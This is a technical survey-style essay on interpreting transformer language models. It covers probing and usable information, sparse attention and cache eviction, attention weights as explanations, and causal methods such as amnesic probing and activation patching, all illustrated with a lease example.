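Even a state with enough room for the whole prompt may hold it in a form that is hard to read. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measures how much a limited reader can extract. One first chooses a family V of readers, such as all linear classifiers. Each reader f sees a hidden state R and assigns a probability to every possible answer Y. The uncertainty that remains for the best reader in the family is

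H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(R)[Y]

where f(R)[Y] is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum.) If H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that cannot see R, the usable information is

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

If half of all leases define "days" as working days, H_V(Y) is one bit. Suppose the best linear reader always gives the right definition a probability of 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so the usable information is about 0.85 bits.

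Suppose the state stores the definition as two binary digits, which are equal for working days and different for calendar days, and each digit on its own is random. No linear reader can do better than chance, so the usable information for linear readers is zero. A reader that can compare the two digits gets the full bit.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt uses three imaginary boxes to explain why "encoded" then means almost nothing. Each box receives a 3SAT problem, where the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables makes a logical formula true. Researchers know of no fast general method, and trying every assignment can take 2ⁿ attempts.

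- The gold box prints an assignment that solves the problem whenever one exists.
- The unk box prints the same solution in code, with "blep" and "fren" for true and false. A coin flip decided which word means which when someone built the box.
- The id box prints a unique serial number for each problem.

A decoder with unlimited resources does equally well with all three boxes. Given only the serial number, it can look up the problem and try every assignment. It would do just as well with the problem itself and no box. A simple reader, by contrast, can learn the unk box's code from a few examples but gets no help from the id box.

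The injectivity theorem guarantees that every prompt has its own hidden state, but assigning each prompt a unique serial number would do the same. If that counts as encoding information, then a printed lease already encodes every date and sum that anyone could work out from it. Trained hidden states are clearly better than serial numbers, because experiments show that simple probes can recover a great deal of information from them, but this does not follow from the theorem.

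Hewitt measures what a representation adds to a baseline, such as the word embeddings, by giving a reader both and subtracting the score that the same kind of reader gets from the baseline alone. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's own score can mislead. In his example, a reader given each word in isolation labels 75% of the parts of speech correctly, and a representation that marks only the exceptions scores 25% by itself, which looks like a failure. A reader given both scores 100%, a gain of 25 percentage points over the baseline.

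One objection is that, on this view, a network counts as encoding more whenever someone invents a better reader. Hewitt replies that every probing result is only a lower bound. He also sets aside whether the network uses what a probe finds, since people may later adapt the network to other tasks. For the lease, however, the relevant readers are those that the model's remaining layers can compute. These include more than linear readers but far fewer than an unlimited search would allow, so a linear probe only approximates them.

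### What later tokens can still reach

Whether line 40 remains available also depends on decisions that engineers make to save time and memory.

| Design | What one step reads | What stays in storage | Can a later token read line 40? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full attention | Every token | Every token | Yes |
| Sparse attention | A selected subset | Every token | Yes, if the selector picks it |
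| Low-precision cache | Every token, rounded | Every token, rounded | Yes, approximately |
| Cache eviction | The tokens that remain | A subset | Not directly, once the system has deleted it |
| Fixed-size memory | The whole memory | A blend of all tokens | Only mixed with other tokens |

DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, uses sparse attention. *HiSparse* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small "indexer" keeps one compact key for every token, scores the whole history against the current query, and passes only the k highest-scoring tokens to the attention step. GLM-5.1 has the same design, with k = 2,048. At that setting, if the lease is 6,000 tokens long, about two thirds of it gets an attention weight of exactly zero in a given layer at a given step.

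The skipped tokens stay in storage, and later steps often select them. On a benchmark of long documents, 30% of the tokens selected at one step had not been selected at the step before. Xie and colleagues built a system that keeps the full cache in the computer's main memory and loads entries onto the graphics processor when the indexer selects them. This doesn't change the outputs, because attention still reads the same entries.

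Zhan, Chen and Shang (2026), in *ResKV*, show what cache eviction removes by splitting the attention formula into kept and evicted tokens:

output = (Σ_kept eᵃ v + Σ_evicted eᵃ v) / (Σ_kept eᵃ + Σ_evicted eᵃ)

Here a is a token's score and v is its value. Eviction drops the second sum from both the numerator and the denominator. Each evicted token may matter little, but a thousand tokens with weights of 0.0003 each make up 30% of the mixture. Nobody can compute the two dropped sums in advance, because the scores depend on future queries.

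Zhan and colleagues instead group the evicted tokens and store each group's average key, average value and size. This improved the results without using more memory, in all 32 settings they report for one long-text benchmark and in 63 of 64 for another, so the evicted tokens had carried useful information. An average may still lose a single word such as "working".

An eviction rule has to predict which tokens later queries will need. Many rules keep the tokens that have received the most attention so far. He and Garner (2025), in *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention*, point out that a password or key fact may have received little. In the lease example, the question comes last, so a system that shrinks the cache before reaching it could delete line 40 because that line has received little attention so far. He and Garner propose a small trained network that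 uses a token and its neighbours, 13 tokens in all, to determine whether each attention head should keep that token.

Recurrent models, including those with "linear attention", replace the growing cache with a memory of constant size. In the simplest version, the memory is a matrix S to which each token adds the product of its value and its key:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

A query q then reads out S_t q. With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), reading with the first key returns exactly the first value. If a third token has the key (0.71, 0.71), reading with the first key returns the first value plus 0.71 times the third. Newer versions learn what to overwrite, but the size of the state stays fixed, so the bit-counting argument applies to the model's entire memory of the text. Designers often add ordinary attention layers to restore direct access to earlier tokens.

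Storing every token at lower precision can also reduce accuracy. In *Dual-QK*, Whang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested caches with about two bits per number. With their best method, which kept every token in the cache, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest fell from 74.7% to 48.0%, while its score on a set of short programming tasks fell only from 96.2% to 95.0%. The method also skipped 40% of the components of each query, so rounding alone may not explain the drop.

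### Top-k selection, evicted tokens and the injectivity theorem

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues does not cover sparse attention with a hard top-k rule, because it requires the final state to be a real-analytic function of the parameters, and such functions are continuous. Under a top-k rule that keeps 2,048 tokens, a tiny change in the parameters can swap the 2,048th and 2,049th tokens in the ranking, which makes the output jump.

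This gap matters because exact collisions become possible. Suppose two long leases differ in a single word, "working" or "calendar", and no later position in any layer selects that word in either lease. Its attention weight is then exactly zero, not just tiny, so no information about the word reaches any later state and the two leases end in identical states. If there are no ties, a small enough change to the parameters leaves the selections unchanged. The collision therefore occurs throughout a region of parameter space with positive volume, whereas the theorem for full attention confines collisions to a set of zero volume.

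Such a collision is probably rare in trained models. Each of the first 2,048 tokens can select every token before it, so sparse attention behaves like full attention there. Tokens that follow an early definition will therefore carry some information about it, and the two leases would collide only if later positions also selected none of those tokens. Even then, the word's own entries would remain in the cache, where tokens in a later question could select them.

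Information from evicted tokens can survive through the same kind of copying. Systems such as ResKV process the whole prompt with full attention and delete cache entries afterwards. By then, a head may have copied the definition from line 40 into the state of "days" on line 212, and the cached keys and values for "days" would still carry it. In exact arithmetic, the theorem guarantees that the last state computed before the deletion still identifies the lease.

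There is less reason to think such copies are good enough for the model to use. When Dehghankar and Asudeh deleted a number's cache entry in their summing test, the error rose sharply, so whatever later tokens had copied did not make up for the loss. He and Garner note that models whose layers attend only to a window of recent tokens lack access to distant ones, even though information could in principle pass from window to window through the layers. A more direct test would be to train probes for the evicted fact on the remaining entries.

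### From hidden states to output scores

Information could also fade as the model turns its hidden states into an answer. *What do your logits know?* tests this with three models that accept images. Each model saw a picture of three to ten simple objects and answered a question such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image?" in one word. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict properties of the picture, first from the hidden states and then from the model's highest output scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes' accuracy was:

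| Property of the object in question | Chance | Best hidden state | Top 2 scores | As many scores as layers | 15 times as many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Shape | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Size | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

The top two scores, for "Yes" and "No", reveal almost nothing about the object. A few dozen scores, mostly for words the model had no reason to output, reveal its colour about as well as the hidden states do. Probes could also predict properties that the question had not mentioned.

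The scores contained less information about the other objects in the picture. Guessing the number of these objects gave an average error of 2.00, compared with 0.60 using the best hidden state, 1.78 using the top two scores, and 0.84 using the largest set of scores.

The paper's figures don't support its claim that the amount of blur or noise in the picture is highly predictable from the top two scores alone. For Qwen, predicting it from those scores gave an error of 0.78, compared with 1.00 for guessing and 0.01 for the best hidden state.

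Commercial services often reveal only the 20 highest scores. Given only those scores, a probe still identified the colour 48% of the time, four times chance.

In these models, much of the information survives until the last step, when the model reduces its scores to a single word. This is evidence against the idea that information irrelevant to the answer fades on the way to the output. But the result comes from short questions about pictures, so it doesn't show what happens to one early word in a long document, such as a 300-line lease.

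### What would settle the dispute

Proponents and critics of the lossless view disagree most about long, ordinary documents processed at the precision that deployed models use. A direct test would do a bit-by-bit comparison of the final states for pairs of real documents that differ in one early word, with lengths ranging from a few hundred to 100,000 tokens.

If the states were identical, the lossless view would be wrong about the last state of that model as people run it. If they differed, but no reader with a realistic amount of computation could tell which word the document contained, the word would be recoverable in principle but not readable in practice, and each side's claim would be correct. If a simple probe could identify the word but the model still answered as though it were absent, lost information could not explain the mistake. Repeating the test with sparse attention, and again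 after evicting entries from the cache, would show how much the result depends on the cache's design.

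## The view that attention shows what the model used

Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information from one token's position to another, as Barbero and colleagues point out. If the definition of "days" on line 40 affected the answer about the notice period, some attention head must have carried it out of line 40, so the attention weights look like a record of what the model used. They are also easy to obtain, since the model computes them anyway, and easy to display as a heat map that shades the words with the largest weights. Researchers have often presented such heat maps as explanations.

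### Retrieval heads

The best evidence for this view comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, in which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that fetch facts from a long text. They hid a sentence, such as a tip to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They scored each head by the fraction of the hidden sentence's tokens to which it gave its largest weight just as the model wrote the same token in its answer. A head that did this for nine of a sentence's ten tokens scored 0.9.

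Over about 600 tests per model, only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Wu and colleagues called the high scorers retrieval heads and switched them off. Switching off the top 50, about 5% of all heads, brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50%. Switching off 50 random heads did much less damage. With some retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich but not the park, and with more off it wrote fluent but invented answers, such as going to the beach. Mistral-7B also got worse at answering questions about recent news articles, by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another, but hardly changed on questions it could answer from memory in a single step.

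Later experiments support this finding. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, switched off 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, and recall of a random five-character code fell from 100% to zero. Switching off 87 random heads had no effect. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that reads long documents as images. Switching off its retrieval heads lowered its score on one benchmark from 48.2% to 5.7%, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 32.2%.

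In these experiments, attention weights correctly identified heads that matter for copying, but only switching those heads off showed that the model used them. The score also gives credit only when the model writes the token that the head attends to. It can therefore detect a head that copies the "60" on line 212 of the lease. But a head that retrieved the definition on line 40 would score zero if the model never copied a word of it, even though the definition could change what the answer should say.

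Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on the scoring rule. Bayram compared two reasonable rules, and the sets of heads they selected in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped by only 22%.

### The dispute over small classifiers

The argument about heat maps began with older and much simpler models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a hidden state h_t for each word. A single attention layer then mixes these states, and the network computes its prediction from the mixture:

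prediction = σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t)

Here α_t is the attention weight of word t, θ is a list of learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Neither held consistently. The paper compared the weights with gradients, which estimate how strongly the prediction responds to each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, the weights' agreement with gradients averaged about 0.37 for film reviews and 0.20 for questions about news stories. For a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, the figures were about 0.65 and 0.48.

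Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the network gave most weight to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. An optimisation procedure found weights that favoured the word "was" and left the prediction at 0.01, where 0 means negative. They concluded that a heat map attributing the prediction to "waste" was misleading, since one attributing it to "was" fitted the prediction equally well.

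The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose θ · h_t is −5 for both words, because the recurrent network has carried the negative tone of the review into the hidden state for "was". Moving weight from one to the other then leaves the sum unchanged. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where the prediction depended on a few telling words.

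Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network learns its attention weights and hidden states together, whereas Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each review without showing that any trained network would produce them. The film reviews average 179 words and the model predicts only one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding an alternative explanation also doesn't make the original one false.

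Their first test replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the network. This made almost no difference on two news-sorting tasks (on one, the score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones), so those tasks cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to measure how much the weights vary anyway. The weights varied a lot for some diabetes cases, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

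Next, they gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word without its context. Arbitrary weights should not improve this network's predictions. The table shows its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and balance missed cases against false alarms.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
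| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the adversarial weights from a network they had trained to imitate the recurrent network's predictions while attending as differently as possible. These weights were much less useful, except on the anaemia dataset, so the recurrent network's weights contained information about which words mattered.

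However, the adversarial training partly confirmed the original complaint, because it produced networks that classified as accurately as the original network but had clearly different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore distinguish a plausible explanation, which gives people a sensible reason for the output, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached it. They think attention can still provide a plausible explanation, but that their results should make researchers hesitate before claiming it provides a faithful one.

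That reading of the exchange seems right, but the exchange settles little about current models. Both papers studied classifiers with one attention layer, where a single heat map shows all the attention. A modern language model has many heads in each of dozens of layers, and its attention weights can be misleading for reasons these experiments did not isolate.

### Large weights on small values

An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the product instead. If α is a token's weight and f(x) is its value after the head's final matrix multiplication, then the token's contribution is

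‖α f(x)‖

A token with a weight of 0.90 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.20, more than twice as much, though a heat map of attention weights would barely shade this second token.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, a language model from 2018, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to full stops, commas and the special token that separates passages, and that changing the separator's weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little, because their vectors tend to be short where their weights are large. BERT also tends to give common words shorter vectors, but not smaller weights, so a heat map of the weights doesn't show this difference. In a German-to-English translation model,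 contributions matched German words to their English translations better than weights did.

This correction is easy and clearly worth making, but it still measures only what a head adds to the residual stream. Two large contributions can cancel, and later layers may not use what the head adds.

### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are the extreme case of a large attention weight on a small value vector. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found that the first token's value vector is close to zero in several models, and that setting it to zero barely reduces performance.

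Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when it is idle, as Gemma 7B's apostrophe head is most of the time. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head that puts all its attention on one token adds nothing only if that token's value is zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) shows that, on tasks where a head should act only when a certain trigger appears, a softmax model must sometimes put nearly all its attention on the first token. A model whose attention uses ReLU instead of softmax doesn't have to do this.

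Fu and colleagues show that the sink works as a volume control. If its value is zero, the head's output is

(1 − α_sink) × (the mixture of all other values)

where the weights inside the mixture again add up to 1. Suppose the sink gets 0.90, line 212 gets 0.08 and the rest of the lease gets 0.02. Line 212 then makes up 80% of the mixture, which the head adds at a tenth of full strength. A heat map would shade the first token dark and line 212 hardly at all.

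Some newer models avoid sinks in different ways, which makes their heat maps look different even when they compute the same thing. GPT-OSS adds a learned number to the denominator of softmax, so the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a separate gate between 0 and 1. In the lease example, line 212 would get a weight of 0.08 in GPT-OSS, and a weight of 0.80 with a gate of 0.1 in Qwen3-Next. Anyone comparing the heat maps without the gate would think Qwen3-Next relied on line 212 ten times as much.

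Weight on a sink can still be informative, because it shows that a head is mostly idle. Wu and colleagues found that when models in the hidden-sentence tests invented an answer, the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token. Sinks may also carry content in some cases. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) studied models that process sound and video, and found that steering attention away from the sinks made them worse. That could be because idle heads started adding noise. But pushing the heads' outputs at other positions towards the sink's value improved performance, which is hard to explain if that value carries no content.

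### When a comma stands for a clause

Attending to a position is also different from reading the word there, because earlier heads may have copied other information to that position. A comma's state may summarise the clause before it, so a head that attends to the comma may in effect be reading the clause. Jain and Wallace suspected in 2019 that their recurrent networks gave poor heat maps for this reason, since each hidden state could depend on every word in the text.

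Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Explain't* that the similarity between a token's hidden state and its original embedding drops substantially by the middle layers. They also shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the heat maps still looked linguistically sensible. A sensible-looking heat map is therefore poor evidence that a model is relating the highlighted words.

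They go too far, though, in suggesting that token identity is lost. A state can move far from its embedding and still identify the token. SIPIT, for example, recovered prompts word for word from hidden states. But the state also contains much other information, and the attention weights in a heat map don't show which part of the state the head passed on.

Some researchers respond by combining attention weights with other measurements. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that weights alone do not determine the output, so they multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The gradient estimates how much the output would rise if the weight increased. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*,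 combine attention scores, values and gradients for Llama and Mistral. Their method did well at finding words whose removal changes the output, but no method was consistently best at finding a small set of words that is enough to reproduce the output.

Gradients help because they assign no importance to information that the rest of the network doesn't use, but they don't undo the mixing. If a deep layer reads the definition of "days" from the state on line 212, these methods attribute the information to line 212 at that layer, even if the definition came from another line.

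### Two experiments from 2026

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when someone tells a model not to use a certain word. The model's average attention was almost the same whether it obeyed or used the word anyway. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently, but someone looking only at the averages could not tell whether the model was about to follow the instruction.

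Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directly changed the attention given to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks), which may help models carry context from one clause to the next. Before softmax, they added a fixed bonus to the score of every function token in every head. They report that the largest bonus raised attention to function tokens five positions back by 16% to 24%. If the model had been giving these tokens too little attention, this increase should have improved its performance.

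| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | None |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | None |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does without determining it. They acknowledge that the models are small, that two seeds are too few to establish harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and that they confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where several of the null results matter most, an attention sink might have absorbed the bonus.

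The paper also gives the effects in points of "degradation", a word it uses both for attention that fades with distance and for predictions that get worse, so it is unclear what the bonus failed to improve. In a separate test, models had to recall one of four made-up names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B recalled the name 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya present this as evidence that fading attention does not predict recall. But attention fades faster in the LLaMA model, so in this comparison faster fading did go with worse recall.

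More interestingly, they found that adding new commas at clause boundaries moved the correct word up by 3,294 places in LLaMA-3.2-3B's ranking of possible next words at a distance of 50 tokens, compared with 280 places for random words inserted at random positions. They infer that function tokens help through what their hidden states compute and not through the attention they receive. But the effect must depend on both, because a new comma affects later positions only if some head attends to it. A more careful conclusion is that these models already gave existing function tokens about as much attention as was useful.

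This is compatible with the evidence for retrieval heads. Making every head attend slightly more to every comma is a crude change, while switching off the few heads that copy an answer removes something the model depends on.

### What low attention to line 40 shows

Whether a weight is low depends on the length of the text. In a lease of 6,000 tokens, equal attention would give each token about 0.00017, so a weight of 0.001 is about six times the average. If a sink takes 80% of the total, the same weight is about 30 times the average for the other tokens. Line 40 also contains several tokens, whose weights add up.

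Suppose line 40's total attention weight in one head is low even by this standard when the model writes "60 days", and its value vectors are not unusually long. Then that head received little directly from line 40 at that step. If this holds for every head in every layer, the position where the model wrote the answer received little directly from line 40.

The definition could still have arrived indirectly, through the state of "days" on line 212 or through a token in the question. To rule that out, one would have to follow the weights along every path from line 40 to the answer. Even this would miss line 40's influence on where later tokens attend. Huang and Chan's tests separate the two effects by blanking out words twice, first with the attention weights held at their original values and then with the model recomputing them. If blanking out line 40 changes the answer only in the second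 case, the line affected the answer by redirecting attention.

The tenant's lawyer could therefore say that the model read little directly from line 40 as it wrote its answer, but not that it ignored the definition or forgot line 40. The line stays in the cache unless the system evicts it, and Dangal and Shakya caution against evicting tokens just because they have received little attention.

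## The view that only information with a causal effect explains behaviour

Suppose a probe can predict from the hidden state of "days" on line 212 whether the lease defines days as working days. Many researchers would say that the stored definition helps explain why the model answered "60 days" only if changing or removing it inside the model would have changed the answer, which the probe's success alone doesn't show. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) test whether a model uses a property for a task by removing the property from its hidden states. If the model uses it, the removal should make the model worse at that task.

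The simplest test of this kind is to change "working" to "calendar" on line 40, run the model again and compare the answers. It requires no access to the model's internals, but it shows only whether the line affected the answer, not where the model stored the definition or which later states carried it. Editing the text also can't remove some properties on their own, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers therefore intervene on the hidden states.

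### Why probes were not enough

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

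Their results for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe's extra 0.1 points are therefore very weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

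Pimentel and colleagues objected that random tags don't resemble language closely enough. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model only memorises each word's tag. They proposed a different control, which compares the information in a hidden state before and after applying some function to it. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

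Control tasks are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 50 probes to predict whether transplanting a given hidden state would succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only a state's position. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes outperformed their controls.

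Control tasks test whether a probe reads the hidden state or memorises, but not whether the model uses what the probe reads. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the states of one network trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

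Much of this information came from pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started out random, accuracy fell to about 63%, but again it hardly mattered whether the training data varied in tense. In an artificial version of the task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could detect it well above chance. The effect was weaker in smaller networks. Training probably does little to remove a harmless detail while the network has room for it.

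How accurately a property can be read from a hidden state also doesn't measure how much that property shapes the state. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed a speech model and identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They point out that the higher accuracy doesn't mean the speaker's identity contributes more to the state. They instead predict the hidden state from a set of known features, leave out one feature at a time, and measure how much worse the prediction gets. This allows a fair comparison between features, but they acknowledge that it is still observational and cannot show what the model uses.

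Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found something similar for individual neurons. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* compared three ways of ranking neurons by their importance for properties such as number or tense. The simplest ranking compares a neuron's average values, for example between singular and plural words. It was the best at finding neurons whose alteration changed the model's predictions, but not the best at finding neurons for a probe to read. The two groups overlapped only partly.

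### Amnesic probing

Researchers had begun to intervene on hidden states by 2018. In work that Belinkov describes, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's states, and the model then did better on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects. Elazar and colleagues took the opposite approach and deleted the property:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property. Its weights define a direction θ in the space of hidden states.
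2. Subtract from every hidden state h its component along that direction.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let the model continue from the altered states, and measure how much worse its predictions are.

For a probe with a single direction, the second step is

h′ = h − (θ · h / ‖θ‖²) θ

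For the state (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the dot product is 3 and the squared length is 1, so we subtract 3 × (1, 0) and get (0, 4). The same procedure makes the first number zero in every state, so no probe can learn anything from that number. With the direction (1, 1), the dot product is 7 and the squared length is 2, so we subtract 3.5 × (1, 1) and get (−0.5, 0.5). Removing this one direction changes both numbers. We need to repeat the procedure because the model may store the same property along several directions, and a newly trained probe will find the next one.

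Deleting many directions could harm a model regardless of what information they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the deleted property as extra input and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, where each hidden state has 768 numbers. They gave BERT every word and had it predict the word at each position, which it normally did with 94% accuracy.

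| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removing random directions | Word accuracy after removing the property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
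| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Part of speech clearly mattered to BERT's predictions. In a harder test, BERT had to fill in hidden words. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech classes cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one sentence, it filled in "rotate" instead of "and". Information about phrase boundaries was easy to read from BERT, but removing it made the predictions very slightly better.

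Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not track importance to the task, and report a rank correlation close to zero (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence because they compared only six properties, and a rank correlation across six items has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. The correlation also depends heavily on grammatical role, which looks like the most important property mainly because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions to remove it. Deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. If importance is measured by the damage beyond this random control, the figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.6, which is still not significant.

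The result for phrase boundaries is more persuasive, since one clear case is enough to show that a readable property need not affect the output. But it holds only for the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT had used phrase boundaries earlier, and when they removed that information from the middle layers in the hidden-word test, predictions got worse. A claim that a model doesn't use some information therefore has to specify the layer.

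### Activation patching

Activation patching, the transplant of a state from one run into another, replaces a piece of information instead of deleting it. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built 29 grammatical tests for this purpose from pairs of sentences such as these:

- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

The researcher runs the model on the second sentence and saves the hidden state at one token and layer. They then run it on the first sentence, replace the state at the matching token and layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the saved state carried information about grammatical number that the model used. Repeating this for every token and layer maps where this information affects the output.

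A whole hidden state contains everything that differs between the two sentences. To test one property, the researcher can swap only the component along a direction a of length 1. If b is the state from the first run and s the state from the second, the new state is

b + ((s − b) · a) a

With b = (3, 4), s = (−1, 7) and a = (1, 0), the result is (−1, 4). The −1 comes from s, the second run, and the 4 is unchanged from b.

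Arora and colleagues measure a patch's effect by the change in the log odds between the two verbs. If "is" was nine times as likely as "are" before the patch, and "are" is four times as likely as "is" afterwards, the score is log(9 × 4), or about 3.6. A patch with no effect scores 0. They tested Pythia, a family of open models. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, swapping along the directions of linear probes scored 3.42 on average, roughly a thirtyfold change in the odds, while random directions scored 0.01. These figures use the best token position at each layer, so they do not describe a typical position, but they show that models often use the directions that probes find.

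### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, went further and identified the layers at which BERT uses grammatical number. They gave BERT sentences with a hidden verb, such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "goes" than to "go". A model can't do this reliably without using the information that "boy" is singular.

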